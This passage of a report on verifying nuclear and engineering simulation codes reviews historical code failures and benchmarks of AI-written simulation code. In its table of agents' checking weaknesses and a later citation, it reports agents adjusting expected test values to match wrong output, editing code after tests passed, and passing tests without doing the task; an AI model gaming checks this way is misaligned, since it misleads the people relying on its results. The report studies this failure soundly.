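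They tried this on Spark, a gas-flow solver. With help from language models, they wrote out its arithmetic step by step and turned it into templates that use symbols instead of specific memory locations. A translator follows fixed rules to replace the symbols, so the same templates and definitions always produce the same code. Language models also helped build the translator, but it runs without them.

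In a simpler version, the team replaced only the references to data. When the symbols described the original memory layout, the compiler produced identical assembly code for the relevant files. This check is exact because identical instructions give the same results on every input, and it needs no proof. It works only if the new code is meant to be the same as the old.

The fuller version has 1,102 lines of arithmetic. Connecting them to a separately written mesh took 255 lines of new code, and running them on a graphics processor took 732. Neither required changes to the arithmetic. In the longest test, a moving vortex, the largest difference from the original solver was 0.006% of the method's own maximum error. The tests were fairly easy, since they covered only a few standard flow problems with the magnetic part of Spark switched off.

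The surrounding code can also affect the answer, since the 255 lines include the exchange of data between blocks of the mesh. When Aschmann and colleagues changed individual rules for choosing time steps but kept the arithmetic the same, some values in a shock-tube test shifted by up to 0.1, about the size of the solver's largest density error in that test. The new rules were alternative choices, not mistakes. Keeping the arithmetic fixed reduces how much a physicist has to review, but the rest of the code still needs testing.

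### Proving the wrong statement

A proof can only show that a program does what its specification says. Boldo and colleagues give the example of a random-number generator that has to return a value between 0 and 1. A program that returned the same number every time would meet that specification.

In the tritium case at Idaho, a more realistic failure, the agent left a term out of its equation. A proof that the code solved the agent's equation would have succeeded despite the error. Trying to prove that the code solved the correct equation would have exposed the mistake, but only if someone had already written that equation down.

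Even with a correct specification, the physics can be wrong. Boldo and colleagues start from the differential equation and leave it to others to check whether the equation matches reality, so proved code still needs validation.

It is also unclear how much a proof adds to good testing. Tests with manufactured solutions did well in the Sandia trial and take far less work than writing thousands of lines of proof, although Boldo and colleagues write that testing "only hints at the correctness" of a program. These tests are probably enough for a short solver with smooth solutions. Proof adds more in cases that tests rarely cover, such as a number exactly halfway between two integers or an overflow late in a long run.

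Requiring a full proof for every high-consequence simulation would currently rule out almost all of them, including those written by people. A more realistic rule would require exact checks where they take little effort, as with MOOSE input files, and save proofs for small routines that many simulations share. Proving a linear solver or translation rule benefits every program that uses it, whereas the proof for the vibrating string covers only one program.

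### How far AI reduces the cost

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software solely to the need to write proofs by hand. *RAIN* (2026) reports that proofs in large projects are often as long as the programs they cover, or much longer. Language models can now do much of this writing, and a proof checker rejects their mistakes.

Success rates vary widely. *Harnessing Code Agents* lists two systems from 2026 that were tested on statements from a standard collection of Coq proofs. One, a model working without the automatic solvers that usually help, proved 33% of about 11,900 statements, and the other proved 48% of a sample of 100. On a different benchmark for verified code, the AI company Harmonic reported 96.8% in 2025, according to *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026). The tasks differ too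 much to compare these figures directly.

Costs are also falling. RAIN, an AI agent built for proofs in Rocq (formerly Coq), succeeded about as often as general coding agents on a sample of theorems, but cost 17% less than Codex with GPT-5.4 and 49% less than Claude Code with DeepSeek V4 Flash. In ForTress, formal checking added only about $200 to the language model cost across all 15 packages.

These results don't yet show that AI can prove a production simulation code correct with little effort. The benchmarks discussed in *Harnessing Code Agents* consist almost entirely of sequential programs and leave out concurrent programs that share memory, whereas large simulations split their work across thousands of processors. Few of the AI results concern rounding or discretisation error. A useful test would give an AI prover the kind of statements that Boldo and colleagues had to prove by hand,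 but for a different equation, since their proofs have been public for years.

If proofs do become easy to produce, most of the remaining work will be checking that they prove the right thing. In ForTress, that took a person-week, even though the rules concerned two well-documented programming languages. For a weapons or reactor code, it would require someone who understands both the physics and the formal language, and few people do.

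## What has gone wrong in past simulation codes

The four views differ partly because their proponents worry about different dangers: coding mistakes, wrong physics, or the use of a sound code on a question it hasn't been tested on. Simulations failed in all these ways long before language models could program, and regulators and investigators have described some of the failures in detail.

People wrote all the codes described here, so keeping AI out would not have prevented any of the failures. The burden-of-proof principle behind such a restriction still applies to some of those failures.

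### The piping code that shut five reactors

On 13 March 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered five US power reactors to shut down or stay shut because of a fault in a computer program. The reactors were Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia. The engineering firm Stone and Webster had used the program to calculate how much stress an earthquake would put on the plants' pipes, including pipes that carry emergency cooling water.

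Denton (1979), the official who signed the Surry orders, explained the fault. An earthquake shakes a plant both sideways and up and down. The program calculated the largest load from each motion separately, then added the two with their plus and minus signs, so loads in opposite directions cancelled. But the two peaks may come at different moments, and this kind of calculation doesn't track when they occur, so one peak can't be relied on to offset the other.

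Suppose the sideways motion puts a load of +10 tonnes on a pipe support and the vertical motion puts −8 tonnes on it. The program would report a load of 2 tonnes. The newer codes take the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(10² + 8²) ≈ 12.8 tonnes

The old program's answer is less than a sixth of that. If both loads had been positive, it would have given 18 tonnes, more than the newer codes would give. The fault made some supports look much safer than they were and others slightly less safe. According to NRC's *Bulletin 79-07* (1979), the fault mattered most in pipes where the sideways and vertical motions each produced loads in both directions.

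Engineers found the fault by accident. According to a chronology that NRC (1979) sent to Congress, Stone and Webster was checking in October 1978 how the Beaver Valley plant was affected by some valves that were heavier than the design had assumed. The firm had analyzed the pipes with a newer program, whose results differed from the original ones, and it blamed the original hand calculations. In November the plant's owner told the commission that the first report had been mistaken and the stresses were acceptable. In December the owner reported that one pipe had needed changes to its supports and that the work was complete.

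The December report mentioned that the two programs added forces differently but did not explain how, and a commission inspector kept asking questions. When the commission's specialists met the two companies on 8 March, they still believed that both programs were acceptable and that someone had made a mistake in the modelling or the inputs. At that meeting they learned how the older program added the forces.

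Over the next few days, early results from new calculations showed that several pipe stresses at Beaver Valley exceeded the allowable limits, the NRC reported. No earthquake tested the pipes, so nobody knows which would have failed. The NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart* says the risk had seemed at least as high as the risk at other reactors of the Three Mile Island type after the accident there. A single earthquake could have broken a cooling pipe and disabled the emergency system meant to deal with the break. The commission estimated the chance of an earthquake stronger than the plants were designed for at roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year.

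The commission lifted the order on Maine Yankee in May 1979 and on Beaver Valley, FitzPatrick and Surry 1 in August. Surry 2 was already shut for unrelated repairs. By October a wider search had found the same way of adding loads in 25 operating reactors, including the original five, although in most of them it had been used for only a few systems.

The program did what its designers intended, so this was not a coding mistake in the usual sense. NRC acknowledged that part of the industry had accepted the method at the time. A test or proof that the program followed its specification would have succeeded. Comparison with an independently developed program exposed the fault, which supports judging code by its behaviour, as long as the comparison does not depend on the same assumptions as the code.

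The development process had mixed results in this case. Good records let Stone and Webster quickly tell the commission that Surry had used the same revision of the program. But the commission had issued guidance on combining loads in December 1974 without checking whether older plants had used unacceptable methods. A check might have exposed the fault four years earlier. A reviewer in the early 1970s who shared the industry's assumptions would probably have approved the program.

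The commission checked the replacement codes in three ways before the plants restarted. The companies solved standard problems whose answers Brookhaven National Laboratory had worked out independently. Brookhaven also solved a representative problem from each plant, and commission staff read parts of the Fortran source to see how it combined the loads. Reading the source was a quick way to look for a known fault, though Roache would have considered it unnecessary.

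The commission was willing to accept a well-known public program for analysing other structures on its history of use alone. This was risky, since engineers had used the piping code at several plants, and even rerun it in a 1974 review of Beaver Valley, without noticing the problem.

### A shortcut in the SASSI earthquake code

SASSI calculates how an earthquake shakes a building and the soil around it. Engineers use its results to decide how strong the building and the equipment inside it need to be. DOE's *OE-3* (2011), a notice to the department's sites, says that the University of California at Berkeley first developed SASSI in 1981 and that the nuclear industry uses it widely, in several modified proprietary versions.

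For a building that is partly underground, the program has to account for the soil that the builders dug out. Its original direct method connects the building and soil models at every grid point in the excavated volume. A later shortcut, the subtraction method, saves a great deal of computing by connecting them only at the surface where the excavation meets the remaining soil. For a cubic excavation with 20 points along each edge, the direct method connects 8,000 points and the subtraction method about 1,800.

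In April 2011 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency that oversees safety at weapons sites, wrote to the Department of Energy about the shortcut, known as the subtraction method. *Accuracy of the Subtraction Model Used in SASSI* (Tabatabaie, 2013) summarises the Board's finding that, above 10 vibrations per second, the subtraction method gave results with peaks and valleys, while the direct method gave smooth and more reasonable ones. A false peak would mainly waste money, but a false valley is more dangerous because an engineer could install a pump or cabinet that is too weak for the actual shaking at that frequency.

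The department replied in July with the *U.S. Department of Energy Report on Technical and Software Quality Assurance Issues*, which covered both the method and how sites controlled the software. In it, the department promised seven corrective actions, and it followed in December with a report on the sites' quality practices (DOE, 2011). It was still writing to the Board about the matter in August 2015 (DOE, 2015).

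The published consequences are delay and doubt, and do not include a collapsed building. At the Device Assembly Facility in Nevada, which has received weapon-grade plutonium, a 2007 study found that the expected ground motion was well above what the design had assumed. According to a Board report quoted by the campaign group SRS Watch in *The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board raises concerns about a seismic hazard* (2019), contractors did not complete the analysis of how the soil and building would respond, because of issues with the analysis software, SASSI.

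Running both methods on one small building at frequencies above 10 vibrations per second would have shown the problem. This is ordinary testing and would have taken little work. An attempt to prove that the shortcut stays close to the direct method at all frequencies should also have failed, but would have taken much more work. Quality procedures were more important afterwards, because several proprietary versions were in use and someone had to find out which sites had used the shortcut, for which buildings and at which frequencies.

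### Errors in reactor cooling codes, measured in degrees

The best public record of small errors in high-consequence codes exists because a US regulation requires it. eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.46) limits the temperature of the cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel, to 2,200 °F. It also requires reactor operators to report, at least once a year, any error that affects the calculated temperature, with an estimate of the effect.

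If the errors and changes add up to more than 50 °F (28 °C), the operator has 30 days to report them and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. The total uses absolute values, so errors of +40 °F and −40 °F count as 80 °F. This is sensible because two large errors that cancel at one plant may not cancel at another.

*10 CFR 50.46 Report of Changes or Errors in ECCS Evaluation Models* (Myers, 2001) lists the known errors and changes for the two Beaver Valley reactors. The codes came from Westinghouse, which also designed the reactors. The table below gives six of the errors. A plus sign means that correcting the error raised the predicted temperature, so the original analysis had made the reactor look too safe.

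| Error | Where it was | Estimated effect of correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| The program calculated the reaction between cladding and steam three times per time step | Code | +72 °F for unit 1, +79 °F for unit 2 |
| Someone copied the wrong core pressure into an input | Input | +73 °F for unit 1 |
| A formula used the change with energy where it needed the change with mass | Code | +20 °F |
| The plant data had a wrong height for a section of pipe | Input | −38 °F for unit 1 |
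| A sign was wrong in the calculation of power within a fuel pellet | Code | Less than 0.1 °F either way |
| A formula left out the strength of gravity, in the code and in its documentation | Code and specification | 0 °F |

The effects of these errors would be hard to guess from their descriptions. A wrong sign, which sounds serious, made almost no difference. A program that calculated the reaction between steam and cladding three times predicted too low a temperature, even though the reaction gives off heat.

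After all the adjustments, the predicted temperature for a large break at unit 1 was 2,167 °F, 33 °F below the limit. The adjustments added 80 °F overall, but their absolute values total 388 °F. Some were improvements to the model rather than corrections of errors. The largest was a reduction of 111 °F from taking account of steam that escapes through a gap in the reactor vessel. Simply adding back that 111 °F gives a prediction of 2,278 °F, 78 °F over the limit. The operator planned a full new analysis by June 2002.

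Each error in the table calls for a different check. A hand calculation of one time step would have exposed the tripled reaction. Where the code used energy in place of mass, the documentation gave the correct formula, so a careful reader or an exact comparison of the code with the documentation could have found the error. Neither would have found the missing gravity term, because the code and the documentation agreed, so someone had to go back to the formula's original source. The wrong pressure calls for comparing the input with the plant's data.

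Poor records made another error harder to fix. Some values for how strongly the cladding radiates heat were much too low, but the documentation did not make clear what they should have been. The engineers chose 0.7 because another Westinghouse code used it in a similar calculation. Recording the reasons for such choices is a large part of what NQA-1 requires.

More recent reports describe ordinary programming mistakes. Ameren Missouri's *10 CFR 50.46 Annual Report* (2020), for the Callaway plant, describes a formula that used degrees Fahrenheit instead of degrees Rankine, which start at absolute zero. Another calculation mixed hours and seconds. Elliott (2025), in *2024*, the annual report of the reactor supplier Framatome, mentions that someone mistyped a correct model in the code. The companies estimated the effect of all three errors at 0 °F.

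That is reassuring, but it doesn't mean someone always reran the full analysis and got the same temperature. For the Fahrenheit mistake, Westinghouse relied on both engineering judgement and trial calculations with a different version of the program. Operators still file these reports, including NRC's *Callaway, Unit 1, 10 CFR 50.46 Annual Report* (2026).

The largest error in these reports came from missing physics. As uranium fuel ages in a reactor, it conducts heat less well, so the pellets run hotter and store more heat when an accident begins. Annacone (2013), in *Report Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.46*, says that the large-break analyses for four reactors at the Catawba and McGuire plants had not explicitly included this loss of conductivity. Cladding temperature peaks twice as water refills the core, and the estimate requested by the commission found that including the effect raised the first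 peak by 114 °F and the second by 15 °F.

The reactors stayed within the limit, at 2,101 °F for McGuire and 2,085 °F for Catawba. These totals include a 75 °F reduction based on newer fuel data. Finding the missing effect required measurements on used fuel and someone to ask whether the model accounted for them, and code verification could not have found it.

### Sleipner A and a mesh that was too coarse

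The Sleipner A platform was meant to produce gas in the Norwegian sector of the North Sea. Its concrete base was a cluster of hollow cells, and the walls between them had to withstand the pressure of deep water. On 23 August 1991, a wall failed as the builders lowered the base into a fjord near Stavanger to test it. Water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the structure sank. The economic loss was about $700 million.

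The Norwegian research organisation SINTEF investigated and found two causes: a serious error in the computer analysis of the walls, and steel reinforcement that was not properly anchored in a critical area. The designers had used NASTRAN, a well-established program that divides a structure into small elements and calculates the stress in each. Their elements were too coarse and badly shaped where the walls met, so the analysis underestimated the shear stress there by about 47%. Shear stress makes one part of a wall slide past the next.

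An underestimate of that size means that the true stress was nearly twice the calculated one. If the calculation gave 53 units, the true stress was 100, so a wall designed to carry 70 would have appeared to have a comfortable safety margin but would have failed. A more careful analysis after the accident predicted failure at a depth of 62 metres, close to the 65 metres at which the wall gave way.

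The equations and the program were therefore good enough to predict the accident, so code verification would not have helped. The designers needed a mesh-refinement study of the places where the walls met. A simple hand calculation by an independent reviewer might also have raised doubts about the wall.

Sleipner is a useful warning about AI-written input files because a model that writes the input often chooses the mesh too, and a program usually runs faster and with less trouble on a coarse mesh. Song and colleagues' equation check for MOOSE files would pass a file with too coarse a mesh, because its score does not cover the mesh.

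### Columbia and debris 400 times too big

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers used a tool called Crater to estimate the damage. Crater predicted how deep a projectile would penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, using a formula fitted to experiments rather than solving physical equations.

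The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared this use of the tool with the tests behind it, which had used projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, about the volume of a large egg. The engineers estimated that the foam was about 1,200 cubic inches (20 litres), 400 times the volume of the largest test projectile. On one slide, they used an even larger estimate of 1,920 cubic inches and acknowledged that the conditions were well outside the test data.

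Crater predicted that the foam could go deeper than the thickness of the tiles in some places. The engineers discounted this because the tool had predicted too much damage in tests with small projectiles and did not account for a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. Both reasons were plausible for small debris, but nobody had tested whether they held for a piece hundreds of times larger.

The fatal damage was also in a different material, the reinforced carbon panels that protected the front edge of the wing. The engineers assessed these panels with a similar formula based on tests with ice, and concluded that the strike did not threaten the shuttle's safe return. On 1 February hot gas entered the wing during re-entry, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. In July the investigators fired a 1.67-pound block of foam at a real panel, and it made a hole about 16 inches across.

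The main mistake was to rely on Crater for something it had never been tested on, and then to dismiss its warning using evidence from small projectiles. Checking Crater's arithmetic or proving the program correct would not have helped. A burden-of-proof rule is supposed to prevent this sort of untested use, and assessors now check for it under NASA's simulation standard.

Better control of the process might also have helped. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had doubts about applying it to such a large piece of foam, but did not consult the more experienced specialists at another site. A rule naming those specialists as independent reviewers would have involved them. Their review might not have changed the outcome, because managers had already turned down requests for pictures of the wing in orbit.

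### The National Ignition Campaign and the missing yield

In the cases above, a fairly easy check would often have been enough. The National Ignition Campaign is a harder case, because its codes were among the best tested in the field. The campaign, at Livermore's National Ignition Facility, aimed to reach ignition by the end of September 2012. Ignition roughly means that the fusion reactions release more energy than the lasers deliver to the target. Simulations had indicated that the design would succeed, but when the campaign ended, the facility was still far from ignition.

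*Detailed implosion modeling of deuterium-tritium layered experiments on the National Ignition Facility* (Clark et al., 2013) compared the experiments with simulations made afterwards. Full two-dimensional simulations of the target usually predicted 5 to 10 times the measured energy output. Most of the other measurements agreed well with the simulations.

Clark and colleagues then simulated the fuel capsule alone, using its measured dimensions and surface roughness. They could match the timing and general shape of the real implosion by adjusting the X-ray energy that drives it, but large differences in output remained. A few three-dimensional simulations reduced some of these differences but not all, and they suggested that either unexpected physics was at work or the imperfections in the capsules were larger than they had assumed.

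*Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009–2012* (Lindl et al., 2014) pointed mainly to two problems. The implosions were less even than planned, and material from the capsule's shell mixed into the hot fuel and cooled it. The codes could represent both effects to some extent, but the result was very sensitive to small flaws, and many simulations treated a three-dimensional object as symmetrical.

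None of the four views would have reliably prevented this wrong prediction. The code could have passed every manufactured-solution test, followed a perfect development process and come with a proof, and the prediction could still have been wrong. Only experiments could show how far off it was. The strongest argument for more caution beforehand is the validation argument that no earlier experiment had come close to these conditions, so success under easier conditions was limited evidence.

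The codes were still useful. Scientists used the measurements to improve the simulations and the designs, and in December 2022 the National Ignition Facility produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. Scientists can improve a code this way only if they can repeat the experiment, and the weapons laboratories can't repeat a full-scale nuclear test.

The campaign also shows that agreement between simulation and experiment can mean little after tuning. The adjusted simulations matched the timing and shape of the implosion but still missed the energy output, which was the most important result.

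### Measuring codes that had not failed

These cases are a selected sample, so counting them would not show which kind of error is most common. Investigators write long reports about sunken platforms and lost spacecraft, but rarely about a silent error that made a bridge slightly too strong. Companies have little reason to publish a mistake they caught before anyone used the result, and failures in weapons codes may be classified. The cooling reports are less selective because operators must report small errors too, but they cover one type of reactor analysis and include only the errors that someone found.

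The mathematician Les Hatton tried to avoid this problem by studying ordinary scientific programs, whether or not they had caused trouble. In *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?*, Hatton and Roberts (1994) used programs that turn recorded echoes from underground into pictures of the rock, which oil companies use to decide where to drill. Separate teams had written about 15 commercial packages for this job, all in Fortran and using the same or similar published mathematics.

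Hatton and Roberts gave nine of the packages the same data and the same settings. The results should have differed only by rounding. Instead, the average disagreement grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code that the data passed through. The differences were not random, so a geologist could have mistaken them for real features of the rock.

The study measured only how much the nine teams' results disagreed. It would have missed any mistake that all the teams made, so the true errors could be larger. Some of the differences may have come from reasonable choices that the published mathematics left open. But Hatton and Roberts also told developers about obvious flaws to try to reduce the disagreement, which suggests that at least part of it came from mistakes. The companies had quality assurance staff and large sets of test data, and Hatton and Roberts considered their standards better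 than average.

Hatton (1997) reported a broader study in *The T Experiments*. This part of the work used an automatic tool to search the source code of more than 100 scientific and engineering packages, without running them, for constructions likely to cause failures. The tool found about 8 serious faults per 1,000 lines in C and about 12 per 1,000 in Fortran. At the Fortran rate, a 100,000-line program would contain about 1,200 serious faults.

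Many of those faults would never affect a result, because the program might reach them only with unusual inputs or not at all. One common kind was a mismatch between a routine and the code that calls it, such as passing a whole number to a routine that takes a decimal. Hatton found such mismatches in about one in seven connections between routines in Fortran and one in 37 in C. Modern Fortran compilers can catch most of them if programmers use the language's newer features, so current codes should have fewer.

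The two studies support different remedies. Automatic checks can find mismatched routines with little effort and without test cases, which favours exact checking. They would have missed most of the disagreement between the seismic packages, which ran normally and produced believable pictures. Comparing independently written programs revealed that disagreement, as well as the fault in the piping code.

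Hatton's numbers are also evidence that human-written code is not an error-free standard for judging language models. But they are almost 30 years old, and a rate of faults per 1,000 lines doesn't measure how often predictions are wrong. A fair comparison would give people and models the same simulation tasks and check their answers against results that neither had seen.

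## How often AI-written simulation code is wrong, and whether AI-written tests show it

The studies so far test language models on simulation tasks but don't give people the same tasks, so they cover only half of that comparison. Several also examine the tests that models write. Judging code by its behaviour requires tests that catch an AI's mistakes, and review requires a checker who doesn't make the same ones.

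### Seventeen finite element tasks

The most detailed study is *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, which Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune published in November 2026. It concerns the finite element method, which divides an object into small elements. The program used for the Sleipner platform relied on the same method.

The 17 tasks include calculating how metal hardens once it starts to yield, how a thin plate bends and how a solid body vibrates. Some tasks repeat the same problem with different amounts of ready-made code supplied, so there are 11 distinct problems. Each prompt gives the equations, the numerical method and the input and output formats, and the model has to write one Python function. Because the prompt supplies the physics, the study provides little evidence about mistakes like the missing tritium term at Idaho.

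Fifteen models tried each task five times without being able to run their code. A program counted as correct only if it matched a reference program on every input in a fixed set. Separately, the same models wrote tests. A test counted as working only if it accepted the reference program and rejected every faulty version the researchers had prepared for it.

| Model | Correct programs | Working tests |
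|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 80.0% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 76.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 42.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.6% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% | 34.7% |
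| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.8% | 44.4% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 40.0% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 36.5% |

The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, therefore got 11 of its 85 programs wrong, ten of them in three tasks. It solved the plate-bending problem every time when the prompt supplied all the supporting functions, and never when the prompt supplied none.

Skill at writing code was a poor guide to skill at writing tests. GPT-5.6 Luna got little more than half its programs right but came third at testing. Fable's tests for the plate problem never worked, even for the versions it solved every time. For the Specht triangle, an element for thin plates, only 4 of 75 attempts to program the basic functions succeeded, but 7 of the 15 models wrote working tests for them every time.

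The published testing scores are hard to convert into an estimate of risk because they combine two kinds of error. A test can reject correct code, which wastes time, or accept faulty code, which is dangerous.

*FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the benchmark, used 33 easier tasks from a first graduate course. Gemini 3 Pro did best at writing code, solving 26 tasks (79%) in all five attempts, and GPT-5 did best at writing tests, at 73.8%. On the harder tasks, Fable 5.1 solved 13 of 17 (76%) in all five attempts, so the newer model is about as consistent on harder work.

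### One success in three tries, or three

Six of the models also worked as coding agents, which could run and revise their programs before submitting one. Hamdi and colleagues built a basic agent called SimpleAgent and tried OpenHands, a general-purpose agent that can edit files and browse the web. They estimated each model's chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and its chance of succeeding all three times.

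| Model | All three right, without running code | At least one of three right, with SimpleAgent | All three right, with SimpleAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.9% | 96.5% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.4% | 85.3% | 64.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 42.9% | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14.1% | 80.0% | 53.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.9% | 78.2% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.8% | 80.6% | 38.2% |

Hamdi and colleagues give an example to explain the gap between the last two columns. Suppose an agent gets a task right in three of five trials. There are ten ways to pick three of the five. Every pick includes at least one success, because only two trials failed, so the first measure is 100%. Only one of the ten picks contains only successes, so the second measure is 10%.

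Claude Opus 5 solved 13 of the 17 tasks in all five trials. The gap between its 85.9% success rate for a single attempt and its 96.5% rate for at least one success in three attempts comes entirely from the other four tasks, which it solved in one, two, two and three trials. A laboratory can benefit from the higher rate only if it can tell which of the three programs is right. If it uses the first program the agent submits, the 85.9% rate applies.

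Being able to run code didn't always help. Compared with a single attempt without running code, SimpleAgent succeeded more often on 41 of the 102 model-task combinations and less often on 12. OpenHands succeeded more often on 31 and less often on 18. Some OpenHands failures were obvious because the agent used up its budget. But GPT-5.6 Luna went from five successes to none on one vibration task while submitting a finished program every time.

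### Input files that run but are wrong

The MOOSE study found serious mismatches in about half of the AI-written input files that ran. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan, 2026) found a similar problem with LAMMPS, a widely used program that simulates materials atom by atom. The researchers gave three requests to eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model wrote ten files per request, so each row below covers 80 files.

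| Request | Ran as written | Fully correct | Ran but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring an aluminium crystal to room temperature | 61 | 58 | 3 |
| Heat a nickel crystal from 300 K to 2,500 K | 26 | 23 | 3 |
| Fire a niobium projectile at a niobium target | 11 | 1 | 10 |

Files that ran were nearly always right for the aluminium crystal but nearly always wrong for the impact, so a successful run was least useful as evidence on the hardest task. Running was also a weak test, because Holbrook and colleagues cut each simulation to ten time steps. However, nine of the ten wrong impact files came from the three newest models, whose files went through an automatic check that no expert had confirmed, so some of those nine might be acceptable.

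Many of the mistakes were in geometry or units. The impact speed was supposed to be 2 kilometres per second, but models often entered it as 2,000, the value in metres per second. In the units LAMMPS simulations normally use for metals, 2,000 means 200 kilometres per second. Some files had the wrong gap between projectile and target, and some left out the target altogether.

Holbrook and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 a tool that checks a file's syntax and tries a short run. Five of the six resulting files were correct, including one for the impact. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small, and the first drafts needed little repair, so the tool may not have helped much. The sixth file passed the tool's checks but made the simulated system 3.3 times too large in every direction, and a person had to look at the results to find the error.

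### Short tasks and million-line codes

Writing a single function with a known answer is very different from changing a production code with millions of lines. At Fable's success rate of 87%, a change that needed ten new functions would be entirely correct only about a quarter of the time, assuming that the mistakes were independent and nobody tested anything. Mistakes can also arise where parts of a large program connect, and these tasks barely test for those.

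Still, changes to a large code are not necessarily harder. An established code already contains many of the supporting functions, and Fable's results on the plate problem show how much those can help. But the benchmark prompt provided exactly the functions the model needed, whereas in a real code the agent has to find them among thousands of others and work out their units and sign conventions.

The results also go out of date quickly. In May 2025, 14 teams at Oak Ridge spent a day trying ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models on nuclear energy problems. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models* (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025) reports that none produced code ready for real use, but that result is now mainly of historical interest. In the LAMMPS study, Claude Opus 4 got 9 of 30 files right, and Opus 4.7, released 11 months later, got 20, although only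 the automatic check supports the second figure. The finite element study tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among other models, and used the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to help analyse their failures.

The exact percentages are therefore a poor basis for a lasting rule. How the failures happen is probably more useful, because a better model may make fewer mistakes without getting better at detecting the rest.

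### What the agents' own tests missed

In the finite element study, agents submitted 249 incorrect programs, each after carrying out some kind of check. Three AI judges read the record of each run, along with the reference program, and classified what was wrong with the checking. They agreed completely on 104 cases, and GPT-6 Astra decided the other 145. A case could fall into several categories.

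| Weakness in the checking | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration program only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted mesh |
| The agent took general consistency checks as evidence that the numbers were right | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 relied on properties such as the symmetry of a matrix |
| The code and the expected results shared an error or an unchecked assumption | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material constant in the same way in both |
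| The agent adjusted the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| The agent changed the code after the last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula after its tests had passed |
| The test allowed too large an error | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error bigger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would have passed |

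The first two weaknesses occurred together in more than half the cases. General checks, such as whether two identical runs give identical results, are weak because an agent could write dozens of them and still miss a mistake like the mug code's doubled coefficient.

An agent can fix poor coverage by testing more cases, but extra tests won't reveal an error that the code and the tests share. If an agent mistakenly doubles a coefficient both in the code and when calculating the expected temperatures, every extra test will pass. The expected temperatures have to come from a source other than the agent.

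These percentages describe only the failed runs. An agent that submits a wrong program after its checks pass has, almost by definition, used inadequate checks. Hamdi and colleagues didn't classify the successful runs, in which many agents may have tested just as poorly but happened to write correct code. The figure for shared errors is more informative because it identifies a particular cause, and it was also among the categories the judges agreed on most.

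Other studies suggest that a model writes worse tests after seeing faulty code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that such tests detected only 14% of faults, significantly fewer than tests written independently. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that only about 3% of the tests models wrote from faulty code exposed the fault, and many confirmed the wrong behaviour. Both studies concern general programming. They suggest a simple precaution, which is to have the tests written from the specification before the model sees the code.

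*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that AI-written tests detected at most about 30% of the faults in AI-written programs, even when the model had inputs that triggered the faults and a description of the correct behaviour. *SpecBench* (2026) found that coding agents can also pass the tests they are given without doing the task.

Some evidence is more favourable to AI-written tests. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), they caught 69% of 29 real bugs from Python projects, while existing human-written tests caught 17%. The comparison favoured the AI, which had extra context about the code around each bug, whereas people had written their tests for general use. Still, the result shows that a model can write good tests when it is directed to the relevant code, so a reviewer who suspects a particular routine could use a model to test it.

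### A second agent as tester

Because so many agents had checked their own work badly, Hamdi and colleagues tried giving the checking to a second agent. The first agent, the coder, writes the function. The second, the tester, gets the same specification and a compiled version of the program, which it can run, but it can't read the source code. The tester writes its own tests, reruns them on every new version and sends comments to the coder. Only the tester can approve the final program.

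With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed rose to 97.6%, and the chance that all three would succeed rose to 88.8%. With the roles reversed, the figures were 91.8% and 84.7%. When each model worked alone and without running code, the chance of three successes was 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable. The 85 runs with Astra as coder cost $65.72, or about 77 cents per program, far less than an engineer's time would cost.

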